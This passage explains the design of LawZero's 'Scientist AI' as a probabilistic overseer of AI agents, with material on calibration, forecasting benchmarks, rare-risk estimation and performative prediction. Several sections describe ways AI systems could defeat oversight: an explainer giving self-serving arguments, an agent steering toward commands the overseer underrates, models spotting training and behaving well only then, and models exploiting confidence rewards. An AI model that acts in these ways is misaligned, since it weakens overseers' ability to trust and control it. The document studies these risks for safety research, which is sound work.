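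The explainer therefore needs to find the explanations that matter without searching through all of them for every question. Bengio and colleagues plan to use **amortized inference**, which means training a network once, using a lot of computation, so that it can then propose good explanations quickly. They cite work on generative flow networks, which are trained to sample explanations in proportion to their weight.

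Suppose the explainer must account for some records about the company's folders using two latent statements. The weight of each combination is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the records.

| Recent backup exists | Another program uses the folders | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |

The weights add up to 10 and the top combination has a weight of 6, so the network should propose it 60% of the time. The network builds each explanation in steps, deciding first whether a backup exists and then whether another program uses the folders. If we picture the weights as water flowing through pipes, eight units flow towards "backup" and two towards "no backup". The eight then split into six for "not in use" and two for "in use". A network that follows the flow picks "backup" with probability 8/10 and then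 "not in use" with probability 6/8, which gives 60%.

We can add up the weights of four combinations, but a large problem has too many, so the network estimates the flows. Training penalises the network whenever the flow into a step differs from the flow out, or the flow into a finished explanation differs from its weight. When all the flows match, the network samples explanations in proportion to their weights, without having listed them all.

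Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead push the network towards the single explanation with the highest weight. In the example, that explanation is wrong 40% of the time. It also leaves out the case where deletion would do the most damage, in which the folders are in use and have no backup. Sampling explanations in proportion to their weight produces this case 10% of the time.

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) used the method to sample causal diagrams, and Bengio and colleagues cite this as an early implementation. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text, where the hidden variable can be a chain of reasoning between a question and its answer. The explainer's output would resemble such a chain but would consist of separate statements that the predictor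 can evaluate one at a time.

Both works predate the published design of the Scientist AI, so they support one part of it but do not test the whole. The 2026 paper on the design contains no experiments. The network corrects its flows only for explanations it builds during training, which is a particular worry at larger scale. If it never builds a certain type of explanation, it gets no feedback on how much weight to give that type.

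### An untrusted explainer and a trusted predictor

The explainer has more freedom than the predictor, because it writes statements and chooses what to consider. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. They compare it to the prover in a mathematical proof system. The prover's proofs can be useful even if nobody trusts the prover, because a reliable verifier checks them.

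The comparison works because proposing a statement is not evidence for it. A consistent predictor gets the same answer whichever statement it averages over. Let v be "the wildcard also matches hidden files", and suppose the predictor gives v a probability of 0.5 and data loss a probability of 0.5 if v is true and 0.18 if v is false. The average is 0.34, the same as before, so an explainer could not make the command more likely to go through by proposing v instead of z.

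An inconsistent predictor loses this protection. If it reached 0.34 through z and 0.2 through v, the explainer could get a lower number by choosing v. An untrusted explainer is therefore safe to use only to the extent that the predictor is consistent on the statements the explainer might show it.

Another danger is that the explainer may leave out something the predictor needs. The paper's example of a useful latent statement is a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network would reach unaided. Similarly, a limited predictor may miss a hazard that it would have recognised if the explainer had mentioned it. This danger arises only because the predictor is limited, which is also why it needs an explainer.

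Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) study a related division of labour in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks a difficult claim into simpler ones, and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The protocol is meant to counter obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw so well that an honest opponent can't find it with a reasonable amount of computation. Its guarantee is theoretical and requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the component probabilities don't change the conclusion much.

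In that protocol, two AI systems compete under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The honesty of LawZero's predictor is instead meant to come from training on fixed data, with no reward for what its answers bring about. LawZero avoids having to design a game that honest players win, but must show that training really produces a neutral predictor.

Small errors in the probability of each step compound over a long argument. If a conclusion needs 50 steps to hold, each with a probability of 99% given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 61%. If the predictor gives each step 98% instead, the result falls to 36%. A reader would probably not notice the difference between 98% and 99% at any step. The training objective penalises the error, but under the log score the penalty is only about 0.003 per step.

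### How consistent existing models are

Tests of ordinary language models give some indication of how much inconsistency the penalty would have to correct. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models obey the rule used in the 0.34 example. Each model saw a set of records and then answered separate questions about y, about z, and about y given each possible value of z. The study sent each question in a separate call, so a model couldn't adjust its answers to match earlier ones.

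In one item, news sources disagreed about whether a textile plant would close. The latent statement was about whether one of the newspapers was careful or careless, which the model had to judge from the newspaper's track record. The correct probability that the newspaper was careful was 0.258. The plant's chance of closing was 0.114 if the newspaper was careful and 0.374 if it was careless, which gives an overall chance of 0.307.

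Potash measured the gap in log-odds between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities. The gap between 0.6 and 0.34 in the earlier example is 1.07. The average gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.08) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.12), less than two percentage points for each, and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.37). All seven models did well when the records stated every number and the item was a plain calculation. They did worse when the records described likelihoods in words such as "usually", especially when a claim had several linked parts. Haiku's average gap on those claims was 0.80.

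Some of the gap was noise from the wording of the question, which averaging over several wordings would reduce. But four of the seven models also had inconsistencies that persisted across three wordings. These mostly varied from item to item, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove them. When a different wording led a model to reason for longer, its answers became neither more nor less consistent.

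The answer implied by averaging over a model's explanations was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model. So adding an explainer to an existing model can't be relied on to produce better probabilities. Training has to improve the probabilities that go into the average.

The gap itself may be more useful, as a warning sign. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, and answers with a gap above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of answers with a gap of at most 0.1. This is partly automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. Still, an overseer could measure the gap without knowing the truth, and abstain when it is large.

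The comparison covers only 95 items per model, and Potash kept only those where the correct probabilities of y and z lay between 0.1 and 0.9. This made the test harder to pass by accident, but the results don't show how consistent the models are about rare disasters. None of the models had LawZero's training, so the study measures consistency before such training, not the training's effect.

### What more computing power improves

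In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that the Scientist AI "becomes safer and more accurate with additional computing power". They contrast it with current AI systems, citing evidence that these become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. Their reason is that the training objective has a single minimum, so more computing power should bring training closer to the one correct answer and leave less room for anything else to influence the result.

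The claim is about getting closer to the posterior, which may differ from the truth. Suppose the company's records come from servers with unusually good backups. Based on those records, the posterior probability that a command will destroy data is 4%, but such commands destroy data 15% of the time on the servers where the agent works. A small, badly trained predictor might answer 7% by mistake, while a larger one would correctly compute 4%. If the company blocks commands above 5%, it would block this one with the small predictor but allow it with the larger one, so the computing power that made the predictor better at its task would also make the company less safe.

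Bengio and colleagues are more careful on this point in their 2026 paper, where they distinguish the posterior from the true distribution and define safety relative to the posterior. They prove that, with enough computing power, the guarded predictor's risk approaches that of an ideal posterior behind the same guardrail. They separately assume that this risk is acceptable.

More or better data could correct the 4%, but only if they bear on the question. A hypothesis with a prior of one in a million needs about 20 independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true, to reach even odds. If no record bears on the hypothesis, its probability stays near one in a million, however much computation is used. Bengio and colleagues also require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already operated in the past. Without this, a predictor trained on past records would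 have no basis for its forecasts. The requirement is reasonable for the laws of physics but harder to rely on for the behaviour of new kinds of AI agent, which an overseer would have to predict.

Even the claim that training approaches the posterior is partly an assumption. Training may stall at a worse solution even when the objective has a single best one. Bengio and colleagues also say that the predictor's error rate need not fall steadily as it approaches the posterior. A given increase in computing power could therefore make the predictor worse on some questions, even if the long-run claim is correct.

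So more computing power should make the system safer if the prior and data are good and training converges. These conditions are plausible for some narrow questions with many measurements. They are much less certain for unprecedented harms, where the 2025 claim matters most.

### No published prototype, and a start from random weights

Experiments on a trained Scientist AI could show how the error changes with scale, but LawZero doesn't appear to have published any. LawZero's *Research* page listed three works in late November 2026, and none reported a trained predictor, an explainer or a complete system. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scales.

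In the one experiment on the list, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activations while it processed one sentence, either by setting some of them to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been processing when they did this. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn to distinguish dropout from noise from examples in the prompt.

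LawZero suggests that this could give a model a clue about whether it is in training, because developers often use dropout in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model with goals could use that clue to behave well only during training. The finding is a reason to want a predictor without goals, but it is not evidence that LawZero's objective would produce one.

Building a prototype is expensive partly because the design starts from random weights rather than an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues see a safety benefit in this. Pursuing a goal takes many coordinated choices, so they consider a random network very unlikely to have coherent goals. They then have to show only that training doesn't introduce such goals.

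This approach would prevent LawZero from reusing the computation that went into existing models. It would have to pay for a full training run, as well as for rewriting the data and training an explainer. Answers would also take more computation. If the explainer proposed 20 sets of five statements, and for each set the predictor evaluated every statement and then the question, one answer would take 120 evaluations instead of one.

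Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could, in principle, match a language model with the same architecture, data and computing power. Contextualization adds information to the text without removing any, so a predictor that knew the probabilities of all possible continuations could recover the probability of each next word. Its answers could therefore contain what a language model learns, but the predictor might not learn it as quickly, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this.

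A cheaper experiment would be to fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. It could, for example, test whether the consistency penalty shrinks the gaps that Potash measured. But the fine-tuned model might keep goals from its earlier training, so a good result would support the objective without showing that the finished predictor had no such goals.

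## Measuring and improving calibration

For most real questions, nobody can compute the posterior, so developers can't directly check how close a trained predictor comes to it. They can instead test its calibration, the agreement between its stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. This test works for any system that gives probabilities, including language models, and nearly all the evidence so far comes from them.

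### Scoring a track record

A recent experiment in mathematics shows how the standard measures work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its exact probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 problems that someone had already solved or whose wording was faulty. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87.

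| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

A **reliability diagram** plots the last column against the one before it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, but all five points here lie far below it. The **expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the number of problems in each band. Here it is 0.513, so the stated chances were about 51 percentage points too high on average.

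ECE depends on where the bands begin and end, and a poor choice of bands can hide errors that an overseer must not make. Suppose a predictor gives 500 commands a 0.1% chance of destroying data when the true chance is 5%, and gives another 500 a 5% chance when the true chance is 0.1%. With the usual ten equal bands, all 1,000 commands fall between 0% and 10%. The average stated chance and the expected share of damaging commands are both 2.55%, so the ECE is about zero. Narrower bands that separate the two groups would reveal an error of 4.9 percentage points on every command.

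The **Brier score** needs no bands. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Like the log score, it is a proper scoring rule. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

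- Reliability = Σ (n_b / N)(p_b − o_b)²
- Resolution = Σ (n_b / N)(o_b − o)²
- Uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in band b, p_b is their average stated probability, and o_b is the share of the events they predicted that happened. N is the total number of forecasts, and o is the share of events that happened across all of them. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

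For the 87 conjectures, reliability is about 0.267, resolution 0.010 and uncertainty 0.093. They combine to 0.350, and the small difference from the actual score of 0.351 comes from grouping forecasts that weren't identical. The model did badly almost entirely because it was miscalibrated. Giving every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have earned a better score, 0.093, but wouldn't have helped a mathematician choose which problem to try first. The model's forecasts would have helped somewhat, since it settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70.

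AUROC is a common measure of this ability to rank. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.714.

The split also shows what is wrong with the overseer that answers 1% to every command when 1% of commands are harmful. Its reliability term is zero, which is perfect, but its resolution is also zero and its AUROC is 0.5. A second overseer checks only for the wildcard from the earlier example, and answers 3.9% when it finds one and 0.25% when it doesn't. It is just as well calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.8, yet its Brier score is 0.0097, only slightly better than the first overseer's 0.0099. When harm is rare, the uncertainty term dominates the Brier score, so a developer who compares overseers by that score alone could easily overlook that the second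 one gives commands with the wildcard about fifteen times the probability of harm it gives the rest.

### How well calibrated language models are

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, measured by the probabilities they gave each option. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that calibration got worse after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many companies have since stopped giving outsiders access to models' internal probabilities, and most researchers now ask a model to state its confidence.

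The two numbers can differ a lot. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether their answer is right, but that the confidence they state follows a nearly unrelated direction in the network's activations. Adjusting the activations so that the stated confidence matched the internal signal substantially reduced calibration error. So some of the miscalibration in the studies below probably arises when a model puts its confidence into words. Better reporting could remove that part without teaching the model anything new.

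*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern psychologists have long known in people.

To isolate the effect of difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated chance averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037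 against 0.150 for the other models.

The simplest explanation for the pattern is noise. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it won't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for oversight because a company most needs an overseer for the hard cases.

Newer models are better on average, but not in every case. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which could only be answered by someone who had been in a certain place on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline. The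 worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

These scores mix accuracy with calibration, because a model can earn a lower Brier score by getting more answers right without being better calibrated. They also cover questions with four fixed options, where the model at least has a list of possible answers.

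ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was severely overconfident on the conjectures, which were a harder setting. Its predicted chance of success averaged 62%, but its success rate was 10%. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the model chose problems it thought it could probably solve. Choosing from a long list by a noisy estimate selects many problems whose estimates are too high. But selection seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. Khaitan and colleagues describe a more specific failure, in which the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof. An overseer could similarly mistake a plausible argument that a command is safe for proof that it is.

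### Rewards that discourage guessing

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that much of the overconfidence comes from how developers test and train models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". When a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

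The remedy is to penalize errors. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, under which a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold set by the test. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 if it answers, and one that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 90% sure.

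Developers can also ask a model for a numerical confidence and score it. The obvious method, rewarding the model with the negative Brier score of its confidence, leaves a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average, while giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest reward possible.

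Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, and q is the stated confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best q is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The 60% answer now earns 0.36 and the absurd one still earns 0, so the model does best by giving its best answer with accurate confidence.

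The log score doesn't work in the same role. Even with a point for correctness, the 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the absurd answer. Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards have this flaw and found models exploiting it on real datasets. LawZero's predictor should not be able to exploit it, because it evaluates a statement chosen by someone else and can't swap it for an easier one. The log score therefore remains suitable for that predictor.

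Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They compared their reward with the usual reward for correctness alone.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
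| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on the trained task but lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, only reduced its ECE to 0.34. The last column is more relevant to an overseer, which will encounter commands and situations unlike those in its training. In that column, the new reward's calibration error was less than half that of ordinary training, but it still averaged 21 points, which would make any threshold near 1% meaningless.

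### Learning from forecasts that came true or didn't

Questions about the news provide training data that human raters don't have to judge. A developer takes a question whose answer is now known, shows the model only material from before the event, and scores its probability against the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model, with the negative Brier score as the reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions. Many of these had open-ended answers, and on those, rewarding both correctness and the Brier score again worked better than rewarding either alone. With the Brier score alone, a model with little confidence in its answer gains almost nothing by getting it right, so it learns little from hard questions.

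The most controlled comparison is by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, five times over, changing only the scoring rule. In theory all five rules reward the same truthful probability. On 965 new questions the results differed anyway:

| Scoring rule | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
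|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The test events happened 28.5% of the time, so always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Training roughly doubled the model's lead over that baseline. Most of the gain was in calibration, because the ranking of events barely improved. All the rules except the last gave similar results, and the main comparison used only one training run per rule. Three of the authors also work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions.

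This kind of training uses reinforcement learning, which LawZero's design treats as a source of hidden goals. The model's reward depends only on its stated probability and an outcome that was settled before training began, so it can't increase its reward by changing the world. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on live questions and waits for them to resolve, which is harmless only as long as the forecasts don't influence the events.

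A subtler problem is that each question has only one outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecast of 60% scores better than the correct forecast of 5%, so the score rewards bad reasoning. These errors cancel out over many similar questions, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that in practice such rewards can teach models to rationalise outcomes.

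### AI forecasters and human ones

Forecasting also lets researchers compare AI probabilities with those of skilled people. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws questions from prediction markets and from public databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

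Parity seems to have come slightly sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A test of the hypothesis that Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The test therefore didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one.

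Tournament results point the same way. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected they would stay ahead until mid-2027. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. It credits the best results to startups that combine several companies' language models and add their own data. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of these startups, describes such wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

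Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. It objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a single round of human forecasts from 2024, and that the statistical adjustment needed to compare them gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment has an interest in disputing parity because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The institute that runs ForecastBench planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

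*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, for which forecasters are given the current market price. Of 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price. None, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the traders who set the price, and an overseer judging a new command has no market price to copy.

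Leaked answers are a further problem when researchers test a system on events that have already happened. A model's training data may extend past its official cutoff date, or a search engine may misdate an article, so that the model is given the outcome it is supposed to predict. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111 on questions that had already resolved, with known leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A few leaks could produce that gap, since turning just 3% of the questions into certainties would lower a score of 0.111 by about 0.003. ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup avoid this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

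The most important gap for oversight is that forecasting tournaments mostly ask whether something will happen, while an overseer has to estimate how much likelier harm becomes *if* an agent runs a command. That is a conditional question, and really a causal one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top human forecasters on such questions. Until someone publishes newer measurements, tournament results are weak evidence of how well the same systems would judge an agent's actions.

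### Checks that need no outcome

Some questions won't resolve for years, and others, such as what an agent intends, have no observable answer. Developers can still check whether the predictor's answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed consistency tests for language-model forecasters that measure an inconsistency by the risk-free profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a predictor gives "this command will destroy data" a probability of 4% and "this command will not destroy data" 90%. At those prices, a trader could pay 94 cents for two bets, one on each statement, that each pay $1 if correct. Exactly one will be correct, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of 6 cents. That profit measures the inconsistency, and it can be calculated without running the command. The same approach can test whether forecasts follow other rules of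 probability.

Damani and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind. When only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in all its different answers should add up to at most 100%. For the model trained with their reward, the sums clustered around 100% on the trained task but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, where the model was sometimes confident in contradictory answers. Its calibration error was also large on those datasets. In Potash's tests of latent statements, larger gaps also went with larger errors.

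A failed consistency check is good evidence that something is wrong. A passed check is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a predictor can ignore the data and still be perfectly consistent. For example, if a predictor were convinced that every folder has a recent backup, no trader could make a riskless profit from it, and only inspecting the servers could show that it was wrong. Developers who trained a model until it passed could also make its answers more consistent but still wrong, unless they kept scoring it against real outcomes.

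### Rare disasters

Outcomes become scarce precisely where an overseer matters most. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, 3,000 trials without harm show only that the risk is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million. A single harmful trial among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

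These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble what the overseer will face. Three thousand rewordings of 30 commands are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 trials without an error only support a limit of about 10%. The figures also don't cover an agent that looks for commands the overseer misjudges, because its proposals won't resemble a random sample.

Checking that a stated probability is accurate is harder than showing that a risk is below some limit. Suppose a predictor gives each of 3,000 commands a 0.1% chance of destroying data. If it is right, about three of them should destroy data. If the true risk is twice as high, about six should, but there is still about a 15% chance that three or fewer will. A company also never learns what a blocked command would have done. It can get some of this missing information by running commands on copies of its servers, at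 least for harms that a copy can reproduce.

The choice of scoring rule also matters more for rare events. Suppose one predictor reports a true 50% as 40%, and another reports a true 1% as 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the second mistake adds less than a hundredth as much to the expected loss as the first. Under the log score, it adds about 70% as much. Training on the Brier score would therefore do very little to stop a predictor from understating a rare disaster by a factor of ten. The log score is better, but only if developers apply it to probabilities that small. For instance, Turtel and colleagues limited all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep training stable, so a forecast of one in a million received the same reward as a forecast of one in a thousand.

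A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by estimating the probability of each step that leads to a disaster. Suppose data is lost only when a backup fails and a command deletes the wrong folder, and each happens about once in a hundred times. A few thousand trials can give a reasonable estimate of each rate, and multiplying the two gives one in ten thousand if the failures are independent. But if both tend to happen on the same neglected servers, the real risk could be close to one in a hundred, and direct evidence of how often they coincide is as scarce as the disaster.

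### Epistemic caution

A predictor can be calibrated on average and still badly underestimate the risk of individual commands, which is a serious error in an overseer. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 commands a 0.5% chance of destroying data, when the evidence supports 0.1% for 990 of them and 40% for the other 10. About five of the 1,000 commands should destroy data, which matches the stated 0.5%, so the predictor is calibrated even though it will approve ten very dangerous commands.

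Bengio and colleagues (2026) therefore set a different standard, which they call **epistemic caution**: the predictor should not be confident where the posterior isn't. They define a failure in terms of a small number ρ. The predictor fails on a question if

- it answers below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or
- it answers above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ.

When ρ is 2%, the predictor fails whenever it estimates a risk below 1% and the posterior is above 2%. It fails on all ten dangerous commands. A predictor that always answered 50% would never fail, however badly calibrated it was, so caution can't replace calibration.

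Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become rare as training continues. When the predictor fails on a question, its answer differs from the posterior by more than ρ/2. The proof assumes that the share of deployment questions with a gap larger than any fixed size shrinks to zero as training proceeds, so the share of failures must also shrink to zero.

This result applies in the limit of unlimited training. It gives no rate, so a company can't use it to estimate how many failures to expect from its current predictor. A smaller ρ also requires a closer match. To rule out confident answers about a one-in-a-million risk, the gap has to be below one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some uncommon questions, and they suggest wide margins for safety-critical uses.

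They also define a version for finite training, which allows failures on a share ε of the questions. With ε at 1%, the predictor in the example would pass, since it fails on exactly 10 commands in 1,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on who chooses the questions. An agent that learned which commands the predictor underrates could propose them far more often than 1% of the time. The guarantee formally covers this case because it applies to whatever questions arise in use, but it then assumes that the predictor is close to the posterior on nearly all the questions, even when an adversary picks them.

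No one can measure epistemic caution directly either, because that would require knowing the posterior. Outcomes can expose some failures, but only if someone notices what the affected cases have in common. Suppose the company ran all 1,000 commands on copies of its servers and noticed that four of the five that destroyed data shared a feature. It could then score commands with that feature separately and discover that 40% of them destroyed data, although the predictor had given each a 0.5% chance of doing so.

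## When a prediction changes the event it predicts

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if a forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the published number is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the number is 30% or higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing.

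Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be accurate once published. A forecast of 50% would be wrong, because publishing it would start the run and raise the true probability to 99%. The 99% forecast has a lower expected loss (the log score with its sign reversed) than the 10% forecast, about 0.06 compared with 0.33, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Training on real outcomes would therefore favour a predictor that causes the collapse by forecasting it, and its track record would look excellent.

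Machine-learning researchers call this **performative prediction**, after the title of a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Sociologists had long written about self-fulfilling prophecies, and economists about reflexivity. The paper distinguishes two senses of "best prediction". A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have a lower expected loss on the outcomes that follow its release, so both 10% and 99% are stable. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when its effect on the outcomes is included, and only 99% is optimal.

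Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because every possible forecast leads to an outcome that makes it inaccurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. In a simplified version, if the forecast probability of a wave is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing, which prevents the wave. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing and the wave arrives.

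### Why a better scoring rule isn't enough

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that accurate forecasts score best when a forecast can affect the outcome. For each such rule, there are cases where an inaccurate forecast scores better than the only accurate one.

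The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how this happens. Suppose 12.5% is the only accurate forecast of a bank's failure, and lowering the published number by one percentage point lowers the true probability by a fifth of a point. Publishing 12.5% gives an expected score of 0.109. Publishing 0% lowers the true probability to 10% and improves the expected score to 0.100, because the bank's survival becomes easier to predict and this outweighs the penalty for inaccuracy. So even a weak influence on the outcome can favour a forecast of no risk when the true risk is 10%.

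Such cases are common, at least in theory. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecast's influence varies smoothly but otherwise randomly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%. In their simulations of simple random worlds with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Forecasts may influence real events very differently, so this figure shows only that the errors need not be small.

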